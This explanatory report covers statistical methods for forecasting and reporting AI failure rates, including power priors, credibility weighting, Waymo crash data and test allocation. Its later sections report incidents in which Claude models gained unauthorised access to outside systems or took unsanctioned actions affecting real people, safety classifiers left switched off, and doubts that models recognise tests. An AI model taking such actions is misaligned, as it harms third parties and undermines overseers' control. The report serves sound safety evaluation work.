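A replacement model starts with almost no test record, and the old model's record, which may be long, describes a different model. Suppose the successor to the model in the five-task example has so far failed 2 of 50 coding tests, while the old model failed 8 of 400. The new tests alone give a failure rate of 4%, with a Wilson interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. Combining the two records gives 10 failures in 450 tests, or 2.2%, but assumes that both models fail at the same rate.

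Simply adding the old model's results to the new model's also does more harm as the old record gets longer. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly their estimate moves to the new system's true rate. Suppose the new model's true failure rate on coding is 4%, and it has failed 16 of 400 tests. Adding the old model's 8 failures in 400 tests gives an estimate of 3.0%. With an old record ten times as long, 80 failures in 4,000 tests, the estimate would be only 2.2%.

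### Discounting the old record

The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced for clinical trials in 2000, is a compromise between using all of the old record and using none of it. It raises the likelihood of the old results to a power *a* between 0 and 1, and uses the result as the prior for the new results. For pass/fail data this is easy to calculate. As *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows, *x* old failures and *y* old passes turn an initial Beta(c, d) prior into

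Beta(ax + c, ay + d)

Each old test therefore counts as a fraction *a* of a new one. The next table starts from a Jeffreys prior and adds the new model's 2 failures in 50 tests.

| Weight *a* | Old record acts like | Estimated coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 failures in 80 tests | 3.1% |
| 1 | 8 failures in 400 tests | 2.3% |

The difficulty is choosing *a*. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the value that best predicts the new results, as measured by the log-likelihood. For a single failure rate and N₀ old tests, it is

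a = 1/(2N₀D + 1)

where D measures how far apart the old rate p₀ and the new rate p are:

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p)]

The old record is then worth E = aN₀ new tests, and

1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D

If the two rates are equal, D is zero and every old test counts in full. If they differ, E cannot exceed 1/(2D), however many old tests there are. For example, if the coding failure rate falls from 2% to 1% with the new model, the 400 old tests are worth 97 new ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 128. If the rate instead doubles to 4%, the 400 old tests are worth 66 new ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 79.

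For rare failures, the limit depends mainly on the factor by which the rate changed. If the rate rose or fell by a factor of 1.5, even an enormous old record should count as only five to seven failures under the formula. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rates of disallowed content across three GPT-5 releases, and the median change is also a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2's sample contained about 36 flagged cases of hate, so by this rule most of that evidence should not count towards GPT-5.4's rate. This estimate is rough because the formula is an approximation that works best when the borrowed record is large.

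An evaluator doesn't know D before testing the new model, but can estimate it from earlier releases. The estimate need not be precise. According to Reznik, using twice the best weight increases the total expected penalty by only about 0.15, however many new results there are to predict. Giving the old results full weight can increase the penalty far more. In one of Reznik's examples, 1,000 old results have a success rate of 30% and the new rate is 50%. The expected penalty over 4,096 new results is 67.4 with full weight and 3.2 with the best weight.

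Some methods instead learn *a* from the data by giving it its own prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that these methods can ignore the old record completely but can never use it in full, even when the two data sets agree perfectly. Reznik considers only the inability to use the old record in full a real loss, because the best weight should approach zero as a mismatched old record grows.

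Drug regulators face the same choice when a company wants to reuse data from earlier trials. In January 2026, the US FDA issued draft guidance that lists this reuse as one application of Bayesian methods. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the agency expects safeguards when companies reuse data and wants them to study in advance how well their method performs. An AI developer should similarly choose how much to discount earlier results before seeing the new model's, because a discount chosen afterwards could be set to hide a bad result.

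### Believing that the new version is no worse

Developers often have reason to think a new model is at least as safe as the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, turn that belief into a constraint on the prior. In their example, a driverless car has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer, when there are fewer dangerous conditions. An assessor is 90% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one. The method finds the lowest resulting confidence that the summer rate is acceptable, across all priors consistent with this and a few other stated beliefs.

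Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Additional winter scenarios help less and less, because they can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. But the figures look too optimistic. For 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, they report a minimum confidence of about 90%, but one prior that meets all their stated conditions gives only 85%.

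Doubt about whether a new version is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing needed to meet a strict safety target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, and a new version in a second city. The assessor is 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and wants 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the new version still needs another 69 million miles without a fatality. The old miles would count in full only if the assessor were certain that the new version was no less safe.

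### Letting old evidence fade

A developer with several earlier releases also has to decide how much less the older ones should count. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, estimates this for insurance together with the credibility weight. Morris replaces a client's average claim rate with

f = Σ λᵏ⁻¹Cₖ / Σ λᵏ⁻¹Eₖ

where Cₖ is the claims and Eₖ the exposure from *k* years ago. At λ = 1 all years count equally per unit of exposure, and as λ approaches 0 only the latest year counts. The final estimate is Zf + (1 − Z)μ, as in ordinary credibility, where μ is the benchmark rate. However, Z is now a logistic function of exposure:

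Z = 1/[1 + exp(−a − b ln E)]

With *b* = 1 and *a* = −ln *K*, Z equals E/(E + K), the Bühlmann–Straub weight. Other values of *b* let the weight rise faster or more slowly with exposure. The data can separate λ from Z because λ determines how influence is divided among past years, while Z determines their total influence.

Morris tested the method on 96 US insurers' commercial car business, fitting it to earlier years and predicting 2006 and 2007. It reduced squared error by 25% compared with standard Bühlmann–Straub (90% interval: 7% to 42%). Much of the improvement came from relaxing the standard assumptions rather than from estimating everything together. A version of Bühlmann–Straub with separate corrections for size, recency and the benchmark came within 2.5% of the new method overall, though it did worse for small insurers. In a second line of insurance, all the methods performed similarly.

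The best λ was 0.60 for small insurers, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.13 for large ones. One year of claims gives large insurers a fairly precise rate, so they gain little from older years. The same should apply to AI evaluations with many tests per release. In another invented example, three successive models failed 20, 12 and 8 of 400 coding tests. Equal weights give an estimated failure rate of 3.3%, λ = 0.60 gives 2.9%, and λ = 0.13 gives 2.2%.

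None of these estimates is below the latest model's 2%, although the trend suggests that the next model's rate will be lower. A weighted average of past rates lags behind steady improvement and can't predict a sudden deterioration. The evaluator must also decide whether to treat a new release as part of an old account or as a new one. In Morris's model, a new account with no history gets Z = 0, so its estimate is the benchmark.

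### Crashes in four cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies these ideas to driverless cars, where both the software and the setting change. It uses 648 reported crashes of Waymo cars from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four US cities. The crash reports list three software versions. The next table gives the study's Bühlmann–Straub estimates, with rates in crashes per million miles.

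| City | Million miles | Crashes | Weight Z | Own rate | Credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 0.455 | 2.90 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 0.394 | 6.98 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 0.315 | 7.23 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 0.115 | 10.15 | 6.12 |
| All four | 116.0 | 648 | | 5.59 | |

Phoenix's estimate is 50% above its own rate, even though 134 crashes would normally measure a rate to within about 9%. All four weights imply a credibility constant K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix has 47 million miles, so its own record gets slightly less than half the weight.

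K is so large because the study measures variation within a city by how much its crash rate changed between software versions and between quarters. Under the standard estimators, the study's weights imply that this variance is about 26 times what chance alone would produce. If crashes were independent events at a constant rate, the same estimators would give a K of about 0.7 million miles and Phoenix a weight of 0.98. With that much variance between versions and quarters, a city's past rate is a poor guide to the next one, however many crashes it is based on.

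Some of that variation may be artificial. The study estimates each city's miles from Waymo's published totals, but it has no actual mileage for each version, and about 99% of the crash records list the same version. If the study divides the miles between versions incorrectly, the crash rates will appear to vary more than they did.

### Borrowing from similar cities

The study gives more influence to cities that resemble the new one, whereas ordinary credibility would pull the new city's estimate towards the average of all four cities. It divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons and describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network learns to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. The study averages the positions of each city's hexagons and compares these averages to score the similarity between any two cities, where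 1 means identical.

The statistical model adds up effects on the logarithm of the crash rate:

ln(rate) = intercept + road and weather effects + city effect + version effect + city–version interaction

The city effects follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations are the similarities between cities. Suppose Waymo had driven only in San Francisco, whose similarity to Boston is 0.87. Boston's expected city effect would be 0.87 times San Francisco's. Its standard deviation would be √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49, times the standard deviation for a city with no similarity to San Francisco.

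In practice, the estimated city effects provided little information to carry over. They were between −0.02 and 0.09, so none changed the crash rate by more than about 9%, and their standard deviations were around 0.45. The six road, weather and time-of-day variables accounted for most of the differences between the forecasts. Data from four cities can't determine six such effects, so the priors strongly influenced the result.

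### Which software version do the forecasts assume?

The study forecasts crash rates for three cities before using any local data. The last column of the next table shows each median multiplied by 6.1, a factor explained below.

| City | Most similar city in the data | Median | 95% interval | Median for the main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 4.2 |
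| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 6.0 |

All three medians are far below the rates in the four observed cities, which range from 2.90 to 10.15. The highest median, Boston's, is about 40% of Phoenix's rate. The upper end of Denver's interval is below the rates of three of the four observed cities. Nothing about the new cities explains such a large improvement.

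The explanation is that the formula for new cities in the study's appendix leaves out the effect of the software version, which amounts to setting it to zero. The formula contains only the intercept, the road and weather effects and the city effect. The model's intercept is 0.02, which corresponds to e^0.02, or 1.02 crashes per million miles. The main software version, which accounts for nearly all the crashes, has an effect of 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or 6.1. Together they give 6.2 crashes per million miles, close to the observed average of 5.59.

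The published forecasts describe a hypothetical software version with an average effect. The other two versions have effects of −0.82 and −0.96, so the three effects average almost zero, but no car in the data ran a version with that average effect. Multiplying the forecasts by 6.1 gives medians of 4.2 to 7.2, within the observed range. This correction is approximate because the intercept and the version effect are both uncertain and their errors are correlated. Correct intervals would require adding the version effect to each simulated draw.

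The omission also affects the study's example of learning from local experience. The example updates each forecast after a first million miles with zero, one or three crashes, and treats one crash as roughly the expected result. At the observed average rate, a million miles would produce five or six crashes, with only a 2.5% chance of one or none.

The effect of a new version is unknown, so a forecast should draw it from the distribution of version effects. Their estimated standard deviation is 1.02, so 95% of new versions would have between about one seventh and seven times the typical crash rate. Three versions are too few to estimate this range well. Similarly, an AI developer needs to use a model's own effect when launching that model in a new product, but allow for how much models differ when releasing a new one.

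An insurer would also need to count liability claims instead of crashes, because the study's data include every reported crash, regardless of who was at fault. In earlier data, Waymo had about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate.

### How many cities it takes to test the method

The study tested its priors by leaving out each city in turn, fitting the models to the other three and predicting the missing city's crashes. A higher log-likelihood (closer to zero) means a better prediction.

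| Model | Phoenix | All four cities |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −86.9 | −133.2 |
| Independent city effects | −5.8 | −28.2 |
| Similarity from raw features | −5.9 | −30.2 |
| Similarity from human crash rates | −5.9 | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −6.0 | −30.2 |

The single rate did badly mainly because of Phoenix. The other three cities had a combined rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, which predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were 134. Models with city effects allowed for a difference of that size. A single rate for all cities is complete pooling, though the study describes the result as partial pooling beating no pooling. The result shows that a forecast for a new city has to allow for differences between cities. It is weak evidence on whether the similarities help, and the simplest model with city effects had the best total.

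The order of the four models with city effects also changed when the researcher refitted them with different random numbers. The researcher then simulated cities whose effects followed the learned similarities exactly, to find out how much data would separate the models. With 648 crashes in four cities, the learned prior usually did better than independent effects, but in about a quarter of simulations it had no advantage. More miles in the same cities would not solve this, because most of the noise comes from having only four city effects to compare.

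With 40 crashes per city, the learned prior needed about twelve cities to beat the raw-feature prior in 80% of simulations. This is a best case because the simulations assume that the learned similarities are correct. Tests of forecasting methods for AI models are also limited by the number of models they cover. OpenAI's study covered four models and only three changes from one to the next, so grading more conversations from each would reveal little about how well a method works for releases in general.

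### Blending a replay with the previous model's rates

A developer with both a replay forecast and the previous model's production rates could combine them, as credibility theory combines two imperfect estimates. Williams and colleagues published 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 that can be used to try this. The following calculation is only an illustration, since the outcomes were already known and nobody registered the method in advance.

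Weighting the two sources' estimates equally on a log scale means taking the square root of their product. For hate, the blend is √(25.1 × 17.9), or 21.2 cases per 100,000 turns. The next table shows four categories, with errors in brackets.

| Category | Simulation | Previous model | Blend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25.1 (1.6×) | 17.9 (2.2×) | 21.2 (1.8×) | 39.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 (2.2×) | 49.0 (1.4×) | 27.5 (1.3×) | 34.5 |
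| Lying about tools | 198.2 (1.04×) | 65.0 (3.2×) | 113.5 (1.8×) | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 (21×) | 11.0 (3.2×) | 4.3 (8.1×) | 35.2 |

The average multiplicative error across all 20 categories, calculated on a log scale, was 1.75× for the simulation, 1.80× for the previous model's rates and 1.74× for the blend. The blend was within a factor of 2 for 16 categories, compared with 15 for the simulation and 13 for the previous model's rates. But its median error was 1.6×, slightly worse than 1.5× for each source alone.

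Blending helps when one forecast is too high and the other too low, which happened in only three of the 20 categories, including claims of real-world experiences. In 16 categories, both forecasts missed in the same direction, so the blended error fell between the two original errors. In 11 of those 16, both forecasts were too low. If the errors had been independent and roughly normal on a log scale, blending would have reduced the average error to about 1.5×.

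A different weight would not have helped much. Even the best weight in hindsight, about 30% on the simulation, gives an average error of 1.74×. Both forecasts depend on GPT-5.2's traffic, so they share any error caused by a change in what users ask.

Results from the new model's own traffic would correct that error. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of flagged replies in the hate category, the first 50,000 graded turns after release would contain about 20 of them. The standard error would then be about 23%, much smaller than the error of either forecast for that category.

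## From a rate to a forecast of incidents, and what to report

To forecast how many failures will occur, an evaluator multiplies the deployment-wide rate by the expected exposure. In the five-task example, the pooled rate of 1.21% and 10 million tasks a day give about 121,000 failures a day. The actual count will differ because chance decides which tasks fail and because the estimated rate may be wrong. If N is the number of tasks, R the estimated rate and σ its standard error, the variance of the count is approximately

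N × R(1 − R) + N²σ²

The first term is binomial noise, with a standard deviation of about 350 failures. The second is uncertainty about the rate, with a standard deviation of about 21,000 failures, based on the pooled standard error of 0.21 percentage points. Together they give a 95% interval of about 80,000 to 162,000 failures a day, and removing the binomial noise would barely change it.

Binomial noise matters more to small customers. The two terms are equal at about 2,750 tasks. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day should expect 12 failures with a standard deviation of 4, and most of that variation comes from binomial noise.

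A longer forecast period does not reduce the uncertainty about the rate, because the same error in the estimate affects every day. Over 30 days the forecast is 3.6 million failures, and its standard error is still 17% of the total.

### Failures that arrive together

The formula assumes that, for a given rate, tasks fail independently. But a faulty update, a broken tool or a prompt that thousands of people copy can make many tasks fail at once. Failure counts then vary more than the binomial model predicts, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

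In a large deployment, even a small correlation between tasks can greatly increase the variance of the incident count. The variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a day and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 10 million tasks and a correlation of one in a million, the variance is 11 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. The table assumes that all tasks on the same day share the stated correlation.

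| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation of the daily count, known rate | 95% interval for one day, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 80,000–162,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,100 | 80,000–162,000 |
| 0.0001 | 11,000 | 75,000–167,000 |
| 0.001 | 35,000 | 42,000–200,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 means the true failure rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points. An evaluator who runs all the tests in one afternoon on one version can't detect this variation, however many tests they run. They could estimate it by repeating a fixed set of tests on different days, or from an earlier model's daily counts. If the daily shifts are independent, they largely average out over a month, so overdispersion matters most for single-day forecasts.

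An interval can miss a cause that occurs rarely but makes many tasks fail at once. In another invented case, a faulty update goes out once every 100 days on average and makes half of all agentic tasks fail for a day. That day has about 364,000 failures, three times the usual number. These updates raise the long-run average by only 2%, and a 95% interval for a single day can exclude them because the chance of one on any given day is 1%. The chance of at least one such day in a month, however, is 26%. The evaluator should report the event as a separate scenario, with its own probability and size.

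Clustering also makes a short period without failures weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. In the example, a rate of one in a million produces an average of ten failures a day. If failures were independent, nearly every day would have between 4 and 17. If they came in bursts of 50, because people share a prompt that triggers them, 82% of days and a quarter of weeks would have none.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. All four had a common cause, a misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet during evaluations built by one partner. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe,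 which makes the rate for all four one in 120 million. Neither rate is a useful forecast, because the number of future incidents depends mostly on whether somebody makes a similar mistake.

Safeguards can fail in the same way. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers, which filter dangerous biology, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Testing a working filter doesn't measure the chance that it is off. If a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests when it is on, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has left it off, the expected miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the tested rate.

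### How insurers treat accumulated losses

Insurers rely on losses averaging out across many customers, which works when claims are independent. They worry about *accumulation*, when one event produces claims from many customers at once. With 10,000 customers and independent losses, the average loss per customer has a standard deviation 1% as large as a single customer's. A correlation of 0.01 between any two customers' losses raises this to 10% through the design effect, and adding more customers barely lowers it.

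*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI services at a capped price and therefore pay when customers use more than expected. It describes three shared shocks: a worse model version that needs more computation for every task, an attack prompt that spreads from user to user, and a single type of failure that triggers refunds across many contracts. The paper suggests using the *marked point process*, a method from cyber insurance in which shocks arrive at random times and have random sizes. An AI developer could use it to model the faulty update above, with one distribution for how often such updates occur and another for how many tasks each one affects.

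The correlation between losses is hard to estimate. The paper says there are no historical records of AI catastrophes to estimate it from, and proposes using cloud outages, attacks through shared software and past faulty model releases as stand-ins. The faulty releases seem the most relevant, and a developer has its own records of them.

Buying AI products from several companies may not spread the risk. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that if insurers' AI vendors all build on one underlying model, an error in it can enter every insurer's calculations together, and a later correction can make them all raise reserves or cut cover in the same region. One advantage of a shared model is that a single repair reaches everyone who adopts it. A forecast should therefore include an uncertain effect common to all cells served by the same model, even when their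 users are unconnected.

Schneider and Szpruch argue in *The New Frontier* that AI which plans and acts for itself requires people to rethink how they measure and insure risk. Many US insurers are excluding the risk for now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

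### Frequency and severity

Insurers estimate how often claims occur separately from how much each one costs. Separating frequency from severity also helps with AI failures, because a clumsy sentence and a deleted database both count as one failure. The next table gives each failure in the five-task example an invented average severity, in arbitrary units, and multiplies it by the pooled number of failures.

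| Task type | Failures a day | Cost per failure | Share of failures | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 21,700 | 1 | 18% | 2% |
| Information lookup | 44,600 | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| Coding | 27,600 | 5 | 23% | 15% |
| Health advice | 20,500 | 20 | 17% | 44% |
| Agentic tool tasks | 6,400 | 50 | 5% | 34% |

The least certain cells now dominate the result. If the agentic failure rate is 4.4% instead of 1.28%, the number of failures rises by 13% but the cost by 83%.

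Average harm can mislead when a few failures are far worse than the rest. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, asks NIST to recommend reporting worst cases and the distribution of severity alongside average scores. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using a language model to check each agent's full record against stated rules and rate how serious each violation was. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed. They also found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved, so a more accurate model won't necessarily fail less dangerously.

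The expected value works for forecasting totals, but an upper limit is better for making decisions when the harm is hard to reverse, the developer could not stop it quickly, or so few tests exist that the expected value comes mostly from the prior. Agentic tasks in the example may meet all three conditions. They are expected to produce 6,400 failures a day, but the upper end of the pooled interval is about 17,000, and the 95% upper limit from their own 20 tests is about 70,000. A developer who would not accept 70,000 failures a day should run more tests or restrict what the model can do before release.

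Upper limits for separate cells should not be added together. Weighting the upper ends of the five pooled intervals by usage gives 2.22%, or 222,000 failures a day, compared with 162,000 for the upper end of the total. The higher figure would require all five cells to be unusually bad at once. That could happen if the grader missed the same kind of failure in all of them, which is another reason to look for shared causes before combining cells.

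### Where to put the next tests

If each cell has usage share wᵢ and a single test there has standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), the variance of the unpooled total is Σ wᵢ²sᵢ²/nᵢ. One more test in a cell reduces this by about wᵢ²sᵢ²/nᵢ². The best split makes that gain equal in every cell, so the number of tests should be proportional to

wᵢ × sᵢ

Survey statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. The evaluator needs rough failure rates to use it, and the pooled estimates are safer than the observed ones, which would give agentic tasks no tests. The fourth column of the table shows the best way to allocate 500 more tests, given the thousand already run on writing. The last column multiplies wᵢ × sᵢ by the invented costs.

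| Task type | Tests so far | Best split of 2,070 tests | Next 500 tests | Best split of 2,070, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 576 | 0 | 83 |
| Information lookup | 600 | 711 | 147 | 103 |
| Coding | 400 | 395 | 15 | 285 |
| Health advice | 50 | 278 | 242 | 803 |
| Agentic tool tasks | 20 | 110 | 96 | 796 |

If the pooled rates are right, the best split of the same number of tests lowers the standard error of the unpooled total from 0.31 to 0.23 percentage points. The original mix would need about 80% more tests to do as well. Splitting the tests by usage share alone gives 0.24 points, so an evaluator who doesn't know the failure rates can still get most of the improvement. Adding the 500 tests as shown lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.21 points, while adding them in the original proportions would lower it only to 0.28.

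The number of tests allocated to agentic tasks depends on the assumed rate. At 5% instead of 1.28%, they would get 203 of the 2,070 tests instead of 110. The best split also depends on what each test costs. If a test in one cell costs four times as much as in the others, that cell should get half as many tests as it otherwise would, because the best number of tests is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per test.

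Severe failures justify departing from the usage-based split if their harm differs greatly between cells, or if a release depends on keeping one cell's failure rate below a limit. The last column shows the first case, where agentic tasks get nearly 800 tests although they make up only 5% of use. In the second case, showing with 95% confidence that agentic tasks fail less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 of them without a failure, whatever their share of use. Even then, half a million tasks a day could produce up to 500 failures daily. For failures much rarer than that, the evaluator should search for the prompts that cause them instead of running more ordinary tests.

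### A report for the five-task example

A reader should be able to recalculate the forecast, change its assumptions and later check whether it was right. The following entries would be enough for the example, though their dates and procedures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards in the tests |
| Grading rule | A failure is a major factual error, an ignored instruction or an unauthorised action; a language model grades every output, and people check a random 1,000 |
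| Unit | One task, from first request to final result |
| Failures / tests | Writing 4/1,000; lookup 9/600; coding 8/400; health 2/50; agentic 0/20 |
| Usage mix | 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5%, from a random log of October 2026 |
| Unpooled rate | 1.31% (95% interval 0.64–1.98%) |
| Pooled rate | 1.21% (95% interval 0.80–1.62%) |
| Forecast | 121,000 failures a day (80,000–162,000) at 10 million tasks a day |
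| Sensitivity to pooling | 1.37% if agentic tasks belong with tasks that fail about 5% of the time |
| Severe failures | Agentic upper limit of 13.9% from its own tests, or 70,000 a day |
| Untested use | None in the log; if 5% of use fell outside the five types, the total could be anywhere from 1.15% to 6.15% |
| Check | January 31, 2027, on 20,000 random tasks with the same grader |

The raw counts are the most useful entry because anyone who disagrees with the pooling can redo the estimate from them. Once people have checked the grader, the report should also give the rate corrected for the grader's errors. In the earlier example, correcting for a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% lowered the unpooled total from 1.31% to 1.02%.

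Fixing the date and sample size of the check in advance stops the developer from choosing a favourable moment later. A sample of 20,000 tasks measures the overall rate with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. If we combine this with the forecast's error, a measured rate between about 0.77% and 1.64% would be consistent with the pooled estimate. The check should also record the usage mix, so that the developer can tell a change in what people ask from a mistaken estimate of how often the model fails. The sample would include about 1,000 agentic tasks, enough to replace the pooled estimate for that cell with a measurement. OpenAI's registered replay forecasts show that a developer can publish predictions before scoring them.

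### What developers and regulators disclose

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra gives several of these entries for coding: the number of flags, the number of tasks, and the number of flags for an earlier model on the same tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives similar information for a severe failure. In 9 of 43 evaluation runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Readers can use these counts to calculate a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The post also states that internet access was on and cyber safeguards were off, so the 21% should not be read as a failure rate in ordinary use.

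Developers usually describe the risk of catastrophe in words, which readers can't score against outcomes as they could a rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two of which call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine more than one piece of evidence at once. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

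Demanding a measured rate for an event that has never happened would be unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini's argument about aircraft software applies here, and a precise number would mostly reflect the prior. But a developer can publish the counts behind each claim and say what later observation would change the rating.

US guidance on reporting is voluntary and still developing. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations covers statistical uncertainty and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The question-level results would supply the raw counts. But the draft focuses on what models can do, and the Princeton researchers want it to treat reliability as a separate objective, with repeated runs and a record of how the results vary.

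Checking a forecast after release is even harder. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. One called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Incident databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, so their counts are poor numerators for a failure rate. The denominators are missing because developers often don't know how other companies use their models unless those companies share that information. Privacy commitments can prevent such sharing, though totals by task type would reveal much less than logs.

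The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Its rules for high-risk systems also require developers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Customers also need a dated usage mix to turn an accuracy level into a forecast. Rao and colleagues also cite research finding that the international standards it assessed define "AI system" differently from the Act.

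### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times between May and November 2026. In the first review, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR criticised the sample size, wording and coarse answer options of a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by five percentage points. Reporting positive, negative and missing answers separately would make such a mistake easy to spot.

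In their October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That objection is serious because a method that would return "low" even if the risk were high provides little evidence that the risk is low. An argument based on limited capabilities also has to be made again for each stronger model.

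METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but made no redactions. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that were missing from the public version. Outside readers therefore saw a more favourable selection of evidence than the reviewers did. A developer that must withhold examples can still publish their number and severity.

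METR had much more access for its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When a model is that close to a threshold, reporting the probability that it has crossed would be more useful than a yes or no.
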